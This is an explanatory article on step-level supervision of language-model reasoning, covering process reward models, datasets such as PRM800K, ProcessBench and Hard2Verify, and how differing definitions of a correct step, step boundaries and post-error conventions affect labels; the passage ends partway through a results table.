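# Verifying reasoning step by step: why reliable step labels are hard to obtain

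## What is step-level supervision, and what is it used for?

Step-level supervision means judging a language model's written solution one step at a time, instead of judging only the final answer, and training on those judgements. Language models do better on many reasoning problems when they write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A step is one segment of this chain, usually a line or a paragraph, that a judge treats as a unit. A step label marks a step as correct or incorrect, and some schemes also allow "neutral".

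*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematical problems, in which experts marked the earliest mistake, if there was one. One problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. In the first paragraph of its solution, the model states that the cosine repeats every 360°. In the second, it subtracts 360 and gets 208. In the third, it replaces cos 208° with cos (−28°) by using the rule that cos θ equals cos (180° − θ), which is false because the sign flips. The solution then reaches cos 28°, but the right answer is 152. Checking the final answer shows only that the solution is wrong, while the experts' label shows that the first mistake is in the third paragraph and that the two before it are correct.

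Outcome supervision is training feedback based only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision is feedback on each step. The two conflict when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and answers 12. Because the answer is right, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the false statement.

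A solution can reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step, and this happens more often on harder problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those from a grade-school set and 51.8% of those from the hardest, olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open models from 2024 and earlier, so the rates may be out of date, but every model in the collection made more such errors as the problems got harder.

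A step label is a judgement about the text of a step. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not match the computation inside the model that produced the answer.

### Reward models for outcomes and for steps

People cannot label every solution a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the labels by giving text a numerical score. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

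In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe how they built both models at OpenAI. For the ORM, they sampled many solutions per problem, checked each final answer automatically, and trained the model to predict at every token (a word or a piece of one) whether the final answer is correct. The target is the same at every token of a solution, and at test time they use only the prediction at the last token. The PRM is trained to predict each step's label after the last token of that step.

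The usual training objective for a PRM is cross-entropy, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in the following form for a solution with K labelled steps:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log (1 − rᵢ) ], summed over i = 1, …, K

Here yᵢ is 1 if step i is labelled correct and 0 if it is not, and rᵢ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that step i is correct, given the problem and all the earlier steps. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the average of L over the labelled solutions. Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each step. If a step is labelled correct and the PRM gave it 0.9, the step adds −log 0.9, about 0.11, to the loss; if the PRM gave it 0.1, the step adds about 2.3. The PRM therefore incurs a large loss when it confidently disagrees with a label, even if the label is wrong.

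Lightman and colleagues chose to stop labelling each solution at its first incorrect step. Outcome and process supervision then both indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision also gives the location of the first one. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

Midway through a solution, an ORM's score is roughly the chance that the solution will end at the right answer, while a PRM's score is the chance that the reasoning is sound. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which built a PRM without human labels, compares two solutions to a problem about an arithmetic sequence. The correct one finds a common difference of −3, and the incorrect one finds −2. The ORM scored the incorrect solution higher, 0.84 to 0.73. The PRM's scores for the incorrect solution started at 0.99, dropped to 0.53 and ended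 at 0.38, while its score for the correct solution ended at 0.93.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that output a score directly from "generative" PRMs, which write a critique of the step before judging it. The broader term "step verifier" covers any system that judges individual steps, including a general language model instructed to do so or a formal proof checker.

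### Turning step scores into one solution score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's user has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. For example, if a four-step solution receives scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is about 0.51 and the minimum is 0.6.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that all the steps are correct. The product also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, which ranks below the four-step solution above, although the minimum rule would rank the ten-step solution well ahead (0.9 against 0.6). Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias but found that the choice between the two rules made little difference. With neutral steps counted as correct, using the product solved 78.2%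 of their test problems and using the minimum solved 77.6%. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages the step scores instead.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps *so far* were correct, so the score after the last step already covers the whole solution. Multiplying the step scores would count doubt about an early step several times.

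### What people do with a step verifier

The simplest use is selection. In best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to the same problem, a verifier scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. The baseline that any verifier must beat is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no verifier. A hybrid, weighted majority voting, adds up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the largest total. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adopts the hybrid for its better results. Uesato and colleagues found it about one percentage point better than plain best-of-N, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

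The verifier can also choose among several candidates for the next step while the solution is in progress. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies this to agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. On TauBench, a test of such agents, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one candidate action per step to 55.7% with nine. But in early experiments on word problems, Uesato and colleagues got slightly worse results from choosing at each step than from choosing among finished solutions.

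A step verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model that writes the solutions (the policy) to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. An ORM gives one reward at the end of the response, while a PRM gives one at the end of each step. If a twenty-step solution has a mistake in step 17, a single low reward at the end counts against the sixteen good steps before it as much as against the mistake, and the policy needs many attempts to learn which steps were good. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and step rewards are meant to ease it.

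Step-level supervision can also help human overseers find errors. Pointing to the line that fails helps someone check a long argument, especially one near the limit of what they can follow. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench with this in mind, as a contribution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. A system can also use a verifier's scores to choose which questions to decline. When Uesato and colleagues had their system decline the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% across all questions to 2.7% among those it answered.

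The standard measure of error-finding is first-error F1. The verifier must identify the earliest incorrect step or mark the solution as flawless, and F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. For example, if a verifier is tested on 100 of each, identifies the exact step in 60 of the flawed solutions (pointing one line too late counts as a miss), and marks 90 of the flawless ones as flawless, its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.72. A verifier that marked every solution as flawless would have accuracies of 0 and 1, which give an F1 of 0 but an ordinary average of 0.5.

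### The early comparisons

In 2022, it was an open question whether step labels were worth collecting. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a natural-language task, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their most outcome-based method started with a model that had seen five worked examples and repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. For both methods, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and took the most common answer.

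The two recipes had nearly the same final-answer error rate, 23.5% for the outcome recipe and 22.3% for the process recipe. When an ORM helped choose among the samples, the rates were 16.6% and 14.8%. The outcome recipe needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied label per question, while the process recipe needed hundreds.

The two recipes differed more in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues defined trace error as the share of problems with a correct final answer in which human raters found a wrong step in the solution. It was 19.8% for the outcome recipe and 11.4% for the process recipe, or 12.4% and 4.4% when an ORM chose the solution. These numbers are noisy. They come from 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that there is an error and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

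This result gives only limited support for step labels, because most of the process supervision in the experiment was imitation of good solutions. Labels on individual steps were used only to train the PRM, on 1,560 labelled solutions. Replacing the ORM with the PRM reduced trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5% and final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%. When used to guide reinforcement learning, the PRM did no better than the ORM, with 12.9% wrong answers compared with 12.7%.

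Uesato and colleagues' explanation was that their ORM had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and warned that this might hold only where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Judging by the ProcessBench counts, it is not rare for wrong steps to lead to right answers on olympiad problems.

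Lightman and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset, drawn from competitions) and far more labels (about 800,000, on 75,000 solutions). They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and let each method pick one. In the paper's 2024 conference version, the PRM scored 78.2%, the ORM 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

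Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the ORM and PRM in that comparison differed in more than their supervision. The ORM had roughly ten times as much training data, while the PRM's data leaned heavily towards wrong but convincing solutions, chosen as the most useful for training. So they ran a smaller experiment in which only the supervision varied. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM instead. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways: the large PRM labelled each step up to the first error, the large PRM labelled the solution as a whole (correct only if every step passed), and a separate check labelled only the final answer. Small reward models trained on the step labels were best at choosing solutions at every data size. Those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels came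 next, and those trained on final-answer checks came last, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the checks accepting right answers reached by bad reasoning.

I think the contrast between the step verdicts and the whole-solution verdicts is the best evidence in either paper, because the same judge labelled the same solutions and the step verdicts added only the location of the error.

 It leaves open how many wrong labels that advantage would survive, since the small models learned from a single, fairly consistent labeller.

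Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 results to scale. In their experiments, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better only as the number of labels grows. They had almost fifty times as many labelled solutions as Uesato and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation, but they also used harder problems and a stronger model.

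A PRM does not always beat majority voting by much. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports best-of-16 results for a model that answers questions about images, on four tests of visual mathematics and reasoning. A standard PRM averaged 54.96% and majority voting 54.32%, and majority voting scored higher on two of the four tests. The task, model and number of samples all differ from the 2023 experiment, so the two gaps do not show a trend, but a user who pays for step labels cannot count on a six-point gain.

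Step labels cost more to obtain than checks of final answers. A program can compare a final answer with the known one at almost no expense. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit reinforcement learning on such automatic checks with substantial gains in mathematics and code, and observe that direct human evaluation grows more expensive as reasoning traces get longer. No comparably reliable program existed for checking intermediate steps, so Uesato and colleagues hired people to do it. Lightman and colleagues did the same, writing that "there is no simple way to automate process supervision".

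## What makes a single reasoning step correct?

Before people can label steps, someone has to tell them what counts as a correct one. Researchers have used at least five standards:

- The step is true, given the facts of the problem.
- The step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, so that it cannot be false if they are true.
- The step is sufficiently justified, meaning that a reader can see from the written solution why it follows.
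- The step advances the solution.
- The step leaves a good chance of reaching the right answer.

Whether a step is true and whether it follows logically are the same for every reader, but whether it is sufficiently justified depends on the reader, because an expert can fill a gap that would stop a student. The chance of reaching the right answer from a step depends on who continues the solution, so a stronger model has a higher chance from the same step.

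A problem that Lightman and colleagues use as an illustration shows how a step can meet one of these standards but not another. The task is to find the odd integer t between 0 and 23 for which t + 2 is the inverse of t modulo 23. This means that t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, written t(t + 2) ≡ 1 (mod 23). GPT-4 solved this in 5.8% of its attempts. In one successful attempt, it completed the square to get (t + 1)² ≡ 2 and used the fact that 5² = 25 ≡ 2. Setting t + 1 = 5 gave t = 4, which is even, so it took the other square root, −5, and got t = −6 ≡ 17. The answer is right, since 17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1.

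In a failed attempt, GPT-4 subtracted 23 from t + 2 and wrote t(t + 2) ≡ t(t − 21). This step is valid modulo 23, because the two sides differ by 23t, but it does not help. The equation is still quadratic, and the coefficient of 2 that made it easy to complete the square has become −21. GPT-4 wrote that the new form "looks simpler", which Lightman and colleagues call a strange justification. The first real error came in the next step, where GPT-4 "factored out" t and replaced t(t − 21) with t(1 − 21), ending up with t = 1.

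The table shows the verdict under each standard for the valid rewriting and, for comparison, for an invented step in which the solver writes t(t + 2) ≡ 1 and then, with no working, "therefore t = 17".

| Standard | t(t + 2) ≡ t(t − 21) (mod 23) | "Therefore t = 17", with no working |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes |
| Follows from the earlier steps | Yes | Yes, since no other odd value in the range fits |
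| Sufficiently justified | Yes, the solver explains the subtraction of 23 | No, the solver gives no reason |
| Advances the solution | No | Yes |
| Leaves a good chance of the right answer | Unknown without sampling continuations | Yes, the solver already has it |

A labeller who checks only for truth passes both the rewriting and the bare answer. One who requires progress passes only the bare answer, and one who requires justification passes only the rewriting.

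In mathematics, a correct lemma follows from the premises whether or not anyone writes down why, so a test of logical consequence alone allows unproved claims. A labeller who wants to see a proof has to ask for justification separately. Even then, graders could disagree about whether the bare answer, 17, needs more justification. A lenient grader could accept it as it stands, because one multiplication confirms that 17 works and the problem specifies that there is only one odd solution.

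The unknown entry in the last row cannot be worked out from the text of the step. The rewriting does not rule out 17, which still satisfies t(t − 21) ≡ 1, but it may make GPT-4 more likely to go wrong. The 5.8% success rate is for whole attempts, so it does not show how often GPT-4 recovers from this step.

### PRM800K's two definitions of "neutral"

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper defines these labels in two ways.

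In the main text, a positive step is "correct and reasonable", a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous. A labeller might choose neutral for a step that is subtly misleading, or for a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In an appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

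The definitions in the main text and the appendix give different labels to some common kinds of step. A correct restatement of the problem is positive under the main text and neutral under the appendix. A valid but poor suggestion is neutral under the main text, but negative under the appendix if the labeller finds it unreasonable. The rewriting t(t + 2) ≡ t(t − 21) is probably neutral under both, under the main text because it is a poor idea and under the appendix because it is correct but makes no progress.

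The published data fit the appendix better. In its release notes, OpenAI annotates an example solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the problem, and the labeller rated it 0 (neutral). According to the notes, the step "isn't incorrect, but it does not make any progress". The second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors. The labeller also rated this step 0, although the reference solution uses the same method. Another labeller could reasonably have counted choosing the right method as progress.

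OpenAI also released the instructions it gave to labellers. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the three options were great, okay and bad. A great step has to be correct, fit its context and be something a smart person might try, and a labeller should be able to check it in about 30 seconds. A step that leads the wrong way can still be great if this is not immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. "Progress" in these labels therefore means that a step looked promising at the time, so a positive label does not show that the step leads to the answer.

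A negative label does not show that a step is false either, because the instructions require labellers to mark a true step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it or if it leads to an obvious dead end. A final answer must also follow clearly from the reasoning before it, so an unsupported "therefore t = 17" would fail.

The instructions leave it partly to labellers to decide where great ends and okay begins. For example, a solver might look for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by listing 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. The early lines are great because they build evidence for a repeating pattern. If the list continues for too long, the solver is stalling, and the labeller should switch to okay. The labeller may switch anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, and the instructions tell labellers that they need not be fully systematic about such cases.

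Lightman and colleagues had a practical reason to separate correct steps from useful ones. In the first phase of labelling, the model proposed several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress.

### Does it matter how neutral steps are scored?

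The PRM trained on these labels gives the probability that each step is positive (p₊), neutral (p₀) or negative (p₋). A user who accepts neutral steps scores the step as p₊ + p₀, and a user who rejects them scores it as p₊. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the score is 0.95 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second.

Lightman and colleagues tried both rules in their best-of-N test. When they scored each solution by the product of its step scores, accepting neutral steps solved 78.2% of the problems and rejecting them solved 77.4%. When they used the minimum step score instead, accepting neutral steps solved 77.6% and rejecting them solved 77.8%. The differences are four problems and one problem out of 500, which are too small to show which rule works better.

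The test provides little evidence about whether the ambiguity is harmless, because it changed only how the researchers read the output of a PRM they had already trained. They did not train a second PRM on labels collected under a different definition, so the test cannot show what a clearer one would have changed.

Best-of-N is also insensitive to this kind of difference, because only the final answer of the top-ranked solution counts. If most candidates open by restating the problem, rejecting neutral steps lowers all their scores and may barely change the ranking. If the two rules choose different solutions with the same correct answer, the success rate stays the same, even if one solution contains a misleading step.

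The choice matters much more for locating errors. In OpenAI's greatest-common-factor example, the labeller rated the first three steps 0, 0 and −1. The third step mistakenly writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. If neutral steps count as correct, the first error is in step 3, but if they count as incorrect, it is in step 1, which only restates the problem. A verifier that correctly identified step 3 would then be marked wrong. The choice would also matter in reinforcement learning, where it would determine whether a model is rewarded for restating the problem.

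### How much justification a step needs

Benchmarks for step verifiers also differ in how much a solver may leave out. Zheng and colleagues told ProcessBench annotators to look for four types of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations or misapplied formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a mathematical idea or of the problem. Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity.

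Annotators have to make the hard decision about what is "necessary". Zheng and colleagues described their list as incomplete and encouraged annotators to also rely on their own expertise. They did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, because they judged the categorisation intractable, so the labels don't show how many of the "errors" in ProcessBench are false statements and how many are true statements with too little support.

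*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a more detailed standard to 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, so there is often no short answer to check. A correct step must contain no computational mistakes and must follow from earlier correct steps. If the step cites a theorem or an earlier result, annotators check that all its conditions hold and that the solver has correctly stated its conclusion and applied it to the problem.

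These guidelines still permit some gaps. For example, a solver may prove one case and then write that a second case follows by a similar argument. The annotator must work out whether the argument carries over, and the step passes if it does. Under the PRM800K instructions, the same step would be labeled bad if checking it took pencil and paper, because the solver is expected to fill the gap. The two projects can therefore give opposite labels to a true and provable claim.

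Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that their annotators rejected and an open verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result after establishing it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The annotators also objected that Claude did not specify the estimate it was using or its choice of n when it applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the multiples of an irrational number are spread between whole numbers. The overgeneralisation and the missing case are clear logical errors, but how much detail a solver should give when citing a theorem is a matter of convention.

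Missing cases are also hard to label, because an omission has no obvious place in the text. The PRM800K instructions give the example of a solver who factors x² + x = 0 as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true, so the instructions rate the division by x as "great" or perhaps "okay". They put the error in the final answer, where it becomes clear that the solver never dealt with x = 0. The Hard2Verify guidelines acknowledge that when a whole proof misses a case, there is no concrete step to mark.

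Other projects are more lenient. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, written for people who grade model-written mathematical proofs, tells graders to accept solutions with typos and small oversights. *GRACE* (2023), which describes a method for steering a model's reasoning one step at a time, asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Under this definition, a true step could count as a major mistake if it led to a dead end.

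*MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark built on grade-school word problems, uses the same positive, neutral and negative labels as PRM800K but defines neutral differently. In MR-GSM8K, a step is positive or neutral if the correct final answer is still attainable, and negative if it departs from the path to the solution. In PRM800K, a neutral step is ambiguous or makes no progress. A model trained on both datasets would therefore see the neutral label used with two different meanings.

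### Criteria for judging reasoning traces

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) groups the many terms in this literature into four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it, and valid if it contains no reasoning error. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs, and it has utility if it contributes to reaching the right answer.

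The same false statement can fail for different reasons. Suppose a solution says that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those facts lead to 1955. A step can also be valid but incoherent. If a solver skips a line in a correct derivation, the next line may still follow from the problem, but a reader cannot see how.

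Two of the four criteria, validity and utility, have more than one definition. Some researchers call a step valid only if it follows directly from the earlier steps, while others require only that it does not contradict them. Many unsupported claims would pass the weaker test. Utility can mean that a step belongs to a known correct solution, or the probability of getting the right answer from that step.

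Some PRMs are trained on estimates of the probability that a step will lead to a correct answer. Those trained on PRM800K learn instead from people's judgements of whether steps are correct and reasonable. Pandit and colleagues write that PRMs measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, which is true of the first kind but not of all PRMs.

A verifier that does well on one criterion may do worse on another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared the same verifiers' scores from earlier papers. Verifiers that were good at detecting contradictions between steps were usually also good at detecting missing premises, so skill at judging validity seems to carry over to judging coherence. In commonsense reasoning, however, performance on validity was only weakly related to performance on groundedness.

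Validity and utility were partly related when Lee and Hockenmaier compared verifiers' error-finding scores on ProcessBench with their best-of-N results. The R² was 0.69, meaning that one score accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other. Among PRMs built on the same base model, those trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding errors than those trained on validity labels. Lee and Hockenmaier ran no new experiments, so these comparisons cover only systems others had already tested. Still, the results suggest that a good best-of-N result is weak evidence that a verifier can recognise a false step.

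### Which disagreements a better definition would remove

A clearer definition could settle whether a true but useless step counts as correct, whether a final answer needs working, and what "neutral" means. A labelling scheme could also record each criterion separately. The rewriting t(t + 2) ≡ t(t − 21) would then be marked true, valid, justified and unhelpful, and each user could decide which marks to train on. However, labellers would have to make several judgements per step instead of one.

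Programs can take over some of these judgements. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends explicit checks over judgements of plausibility where possible. Its examples include verifying arithmetic, checking proofs in formal systems and replaying an agent's tool calls. A program can easily confirm that rewriting t(t + 2) − t(t − 21) as 23t is valid, but this check doesn't show whether the step was worth making.

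Researchers also have to decide what the labeller can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses several prompts for finding the first error in a physics solution. One shows the grader only the solution up to the current step, so the grader cannot mark down a sound step because the approach failed later. Another supplies the correct final answer, with a warning that a solution can reach it after a false step. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one approach.

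How much a proof may leave out is a matter of degree. Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on which trivial steps a solver may omit. In their example, one group of annotators had marked the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in an explanation, while another group had marked it as unnecessary. Both groups understood the sentence but disagreed about how much a reader needs to be told.

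A threshold such as PRM800K's 30 seconds gives labellers a common standard, but how long a step takes still depends on the reader. Someone used to modular arithmetic sees at once that 5² ≡ 2 (mod 23), while others have to work it out. The PRM800K instructions allow extra time for labellers who are rusty in the relevant area. A stricter guide could also specify the intended reader, such as an olympiad grader or a first-year student. This would make the labels more consistent, although some steps would still be close to the threshold.

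With graded scores, these cases don't have to be labeled yes or no. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates whole solutions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and a solution with minor factual errors can still get a 4 for factuality. But a score for the whole solution does not identify the step that failed.

Graders can also record their doubt. INSAIT provides a checkbox for unsure graders, and suggests using it when a mistake seems small enough for full marks but they aren't certain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses a score from 0 to 100 for confidence that a step contains an error. A score of 60 could mean that the grader couldn't verify the algebra, or that the algebra was clear but the missing justification was borderline. More checking can resolve doubt about the algebra, but the borderline case requires deciding how strict to be.

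## Where does a step begin, and what if an earlier step is wrong or later taken back?

People who agree on what makes a step correct can still label the same solution differently. They may divide the text into steps at different places, or disagree about steps that build on a mistake or that the solver later withdraws.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers commonly use blank lines to mark where a step ends, but models use blank lines inconsistently. Some solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for ProcessBench consisted of many short, logically incomplete fragments, while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded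 any solution whose final answer changed. The resulting solutions averaged five to nine steps, depending on problem difficulty.

Re-splitting makes steps more uniform, but there is usually more than one reasonable way to divide a solution. In the ProcessBench solution that looks for an n with cos n° = cos 568°, the experts marked the third paragraph as the first error. That paragraph contains four claims:

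1. The answer must lie between 0 and 180.
2. The cosine is symmetric about 180°.
3. Therefore cos θ = cos (180° − θ).
4. Therefore cos 208° = cos (−28°).

The first two claims are true, the third is wrong, and the fourth follows from the third. Symmetry about 180° means that cos θ = cos (360° − θ), which would have turned cos 208° into cos 152° and given the right answer, 152. The first error is in step 3 if the whole paragraph is one step, but in step 5 if each claim is a step. In the second case, the fourth claim becomes a separate step after the error.

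A PRM would also learn from different text in the two cases. If the whole paragraph gets one label, that negative label covers two true claims as well as the false ones. Labelling each claim separately limits the first negative label to the false identity, but a labeller has to judge four steps instead of one. Finer steps also tend to lower a solution's score under the product rule, even though the reasoning is the same.

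Paragraph-sized steps are impractical for long reasoning traces. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 traces that average about 4,400 tokens. They found that many paragraphs were too small to label usefully, so they had GPT-4 group them into sections, each covering one subtask, and split any section with more than 50 paragraphs. The traces have 16 sections on average. When annotators find an error in a section, they also record the paragraph where it first occurs.

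Another option is to have the model write separate steps from the start. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares models that generate one complete thought at a time with models that write undivided reasoning. The researchers asked each model to locate its mistake in problems it had answered wrongly, by giving the number of the faulty thought or, if the reasoning was undivided, by quoting the faulty text. Across six sets of problems, models corrected themselves more often when they had written in separate thoughts. Because the two groups also differed in how they pointed to a mistake, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from clearer step boundaries.

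### Steps after the first error

In the fourth paragraph of the cosine solution, the solver correctly states that cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. However, the solver needs this fact only because of the false identity in the previous paragraph, and the step leads away from 152. Whether the step is labelled correct depends on the labelling convention.

Suppose the solver then adds, "So cos 568° = cos 28°." This line follows from the earlier ones, but it is false, since cos 568° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about 0.88. The table shows how three conventions would treat each line.

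| Line | Stop at the first error | Count everything derived from an error as wrong | Judge each step against its own premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos 568° = cos 208° | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| cos 208° = cos (−28°), from the false identity | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| cos (−28°) = cos 28° | No label | Probably incorrect, since the solver is pursuing the mistake | Correct, since it needs no earlier step |
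| "So cos 568° = cos 28°" (invented) | No label | Incorrect | Sound, but built on a mistake |

Labeling in PRM800K and ProcessBench stops at the first error. Zheng and colleagues explain that later steps are ambiguous, because a solver who wrongly calculates x = 2 may go on to do valid algebra with that value. In PRM800K's second phase, the solutions themselves end at the first error. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only 90 PRM800K solutions, all from the first phase, as test cases for finding errors.

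Stopping at the first error also limits training, because the usual training objective for first-error labels covers only the steps up to and including the error (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). Suppose the PRM gives five steps scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first error is in step 3. Training raises the probability that the PRM assigns to the first error being there, which is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. The scores for steps 4 and 5 have no effect. The PRM therefore gets no direct training on how to score steps that follow a mistake, yet a user who multiplies all five scores will include those steps. First-error labels also omit any second, independent mistake and any sign that the solver recovered.

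Hard2Verify uses the stricter convention, in which any step that contains a mistake or derives from one is incorrect. Some exam graders instead give credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong value, which is known as "error carried forward". Pandit and colleagues rejected this practice, following the standards of mathematical competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as incorrect, but this is not the rate at which models make new mistakes, because one early mistake can make many later steps incorrect. The labels do not separate new mistakes from valid deductions based on an earlier wrong value.

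This convention can also make a verifier score higher on labelling every step than on finding the first mistake. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) of 85.8 for labelling every step and 69.7 for finding the first error. A verifier that flags a mistake one step late fails the first-error test but can still label most of the later steps correctly, which may explain part of the gap.

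If the steps are divided the same way, all three conventions agree on whether a solution contains a mistake and where the first one is. The choice among them therefore does not change first-error F1, but it can change the labels used to train a PRM and any score that counts every step.

### Judging a step by its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, distinguish a faulty step from a sound step that builds on an earlier faulty one. They first ask a language model which earlier steps each step relies on. These premises should include everything needed to verify the step and nothing else.

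The model then checks the step for mathematical errors, given only the step, and for logical inconsistencies, given only the step and its premises. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps and marks a sound step as an "accumulation error" if it has an incorrect premise. Mistakes in the step itself are "native errors".

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for problems from four math datasets. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5, so the reference labels are somewhat noisy.

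Larger models were good at finding premises. Llama 3.1 70B identified 96% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. The table shows how accurately the same model then classified steps in grade-school solutions with wrong final answers. In the baseline, the model received the whole solution up to the current step and labeled that step directly.

| Type of step | Whole solution so far | Premises only |
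|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

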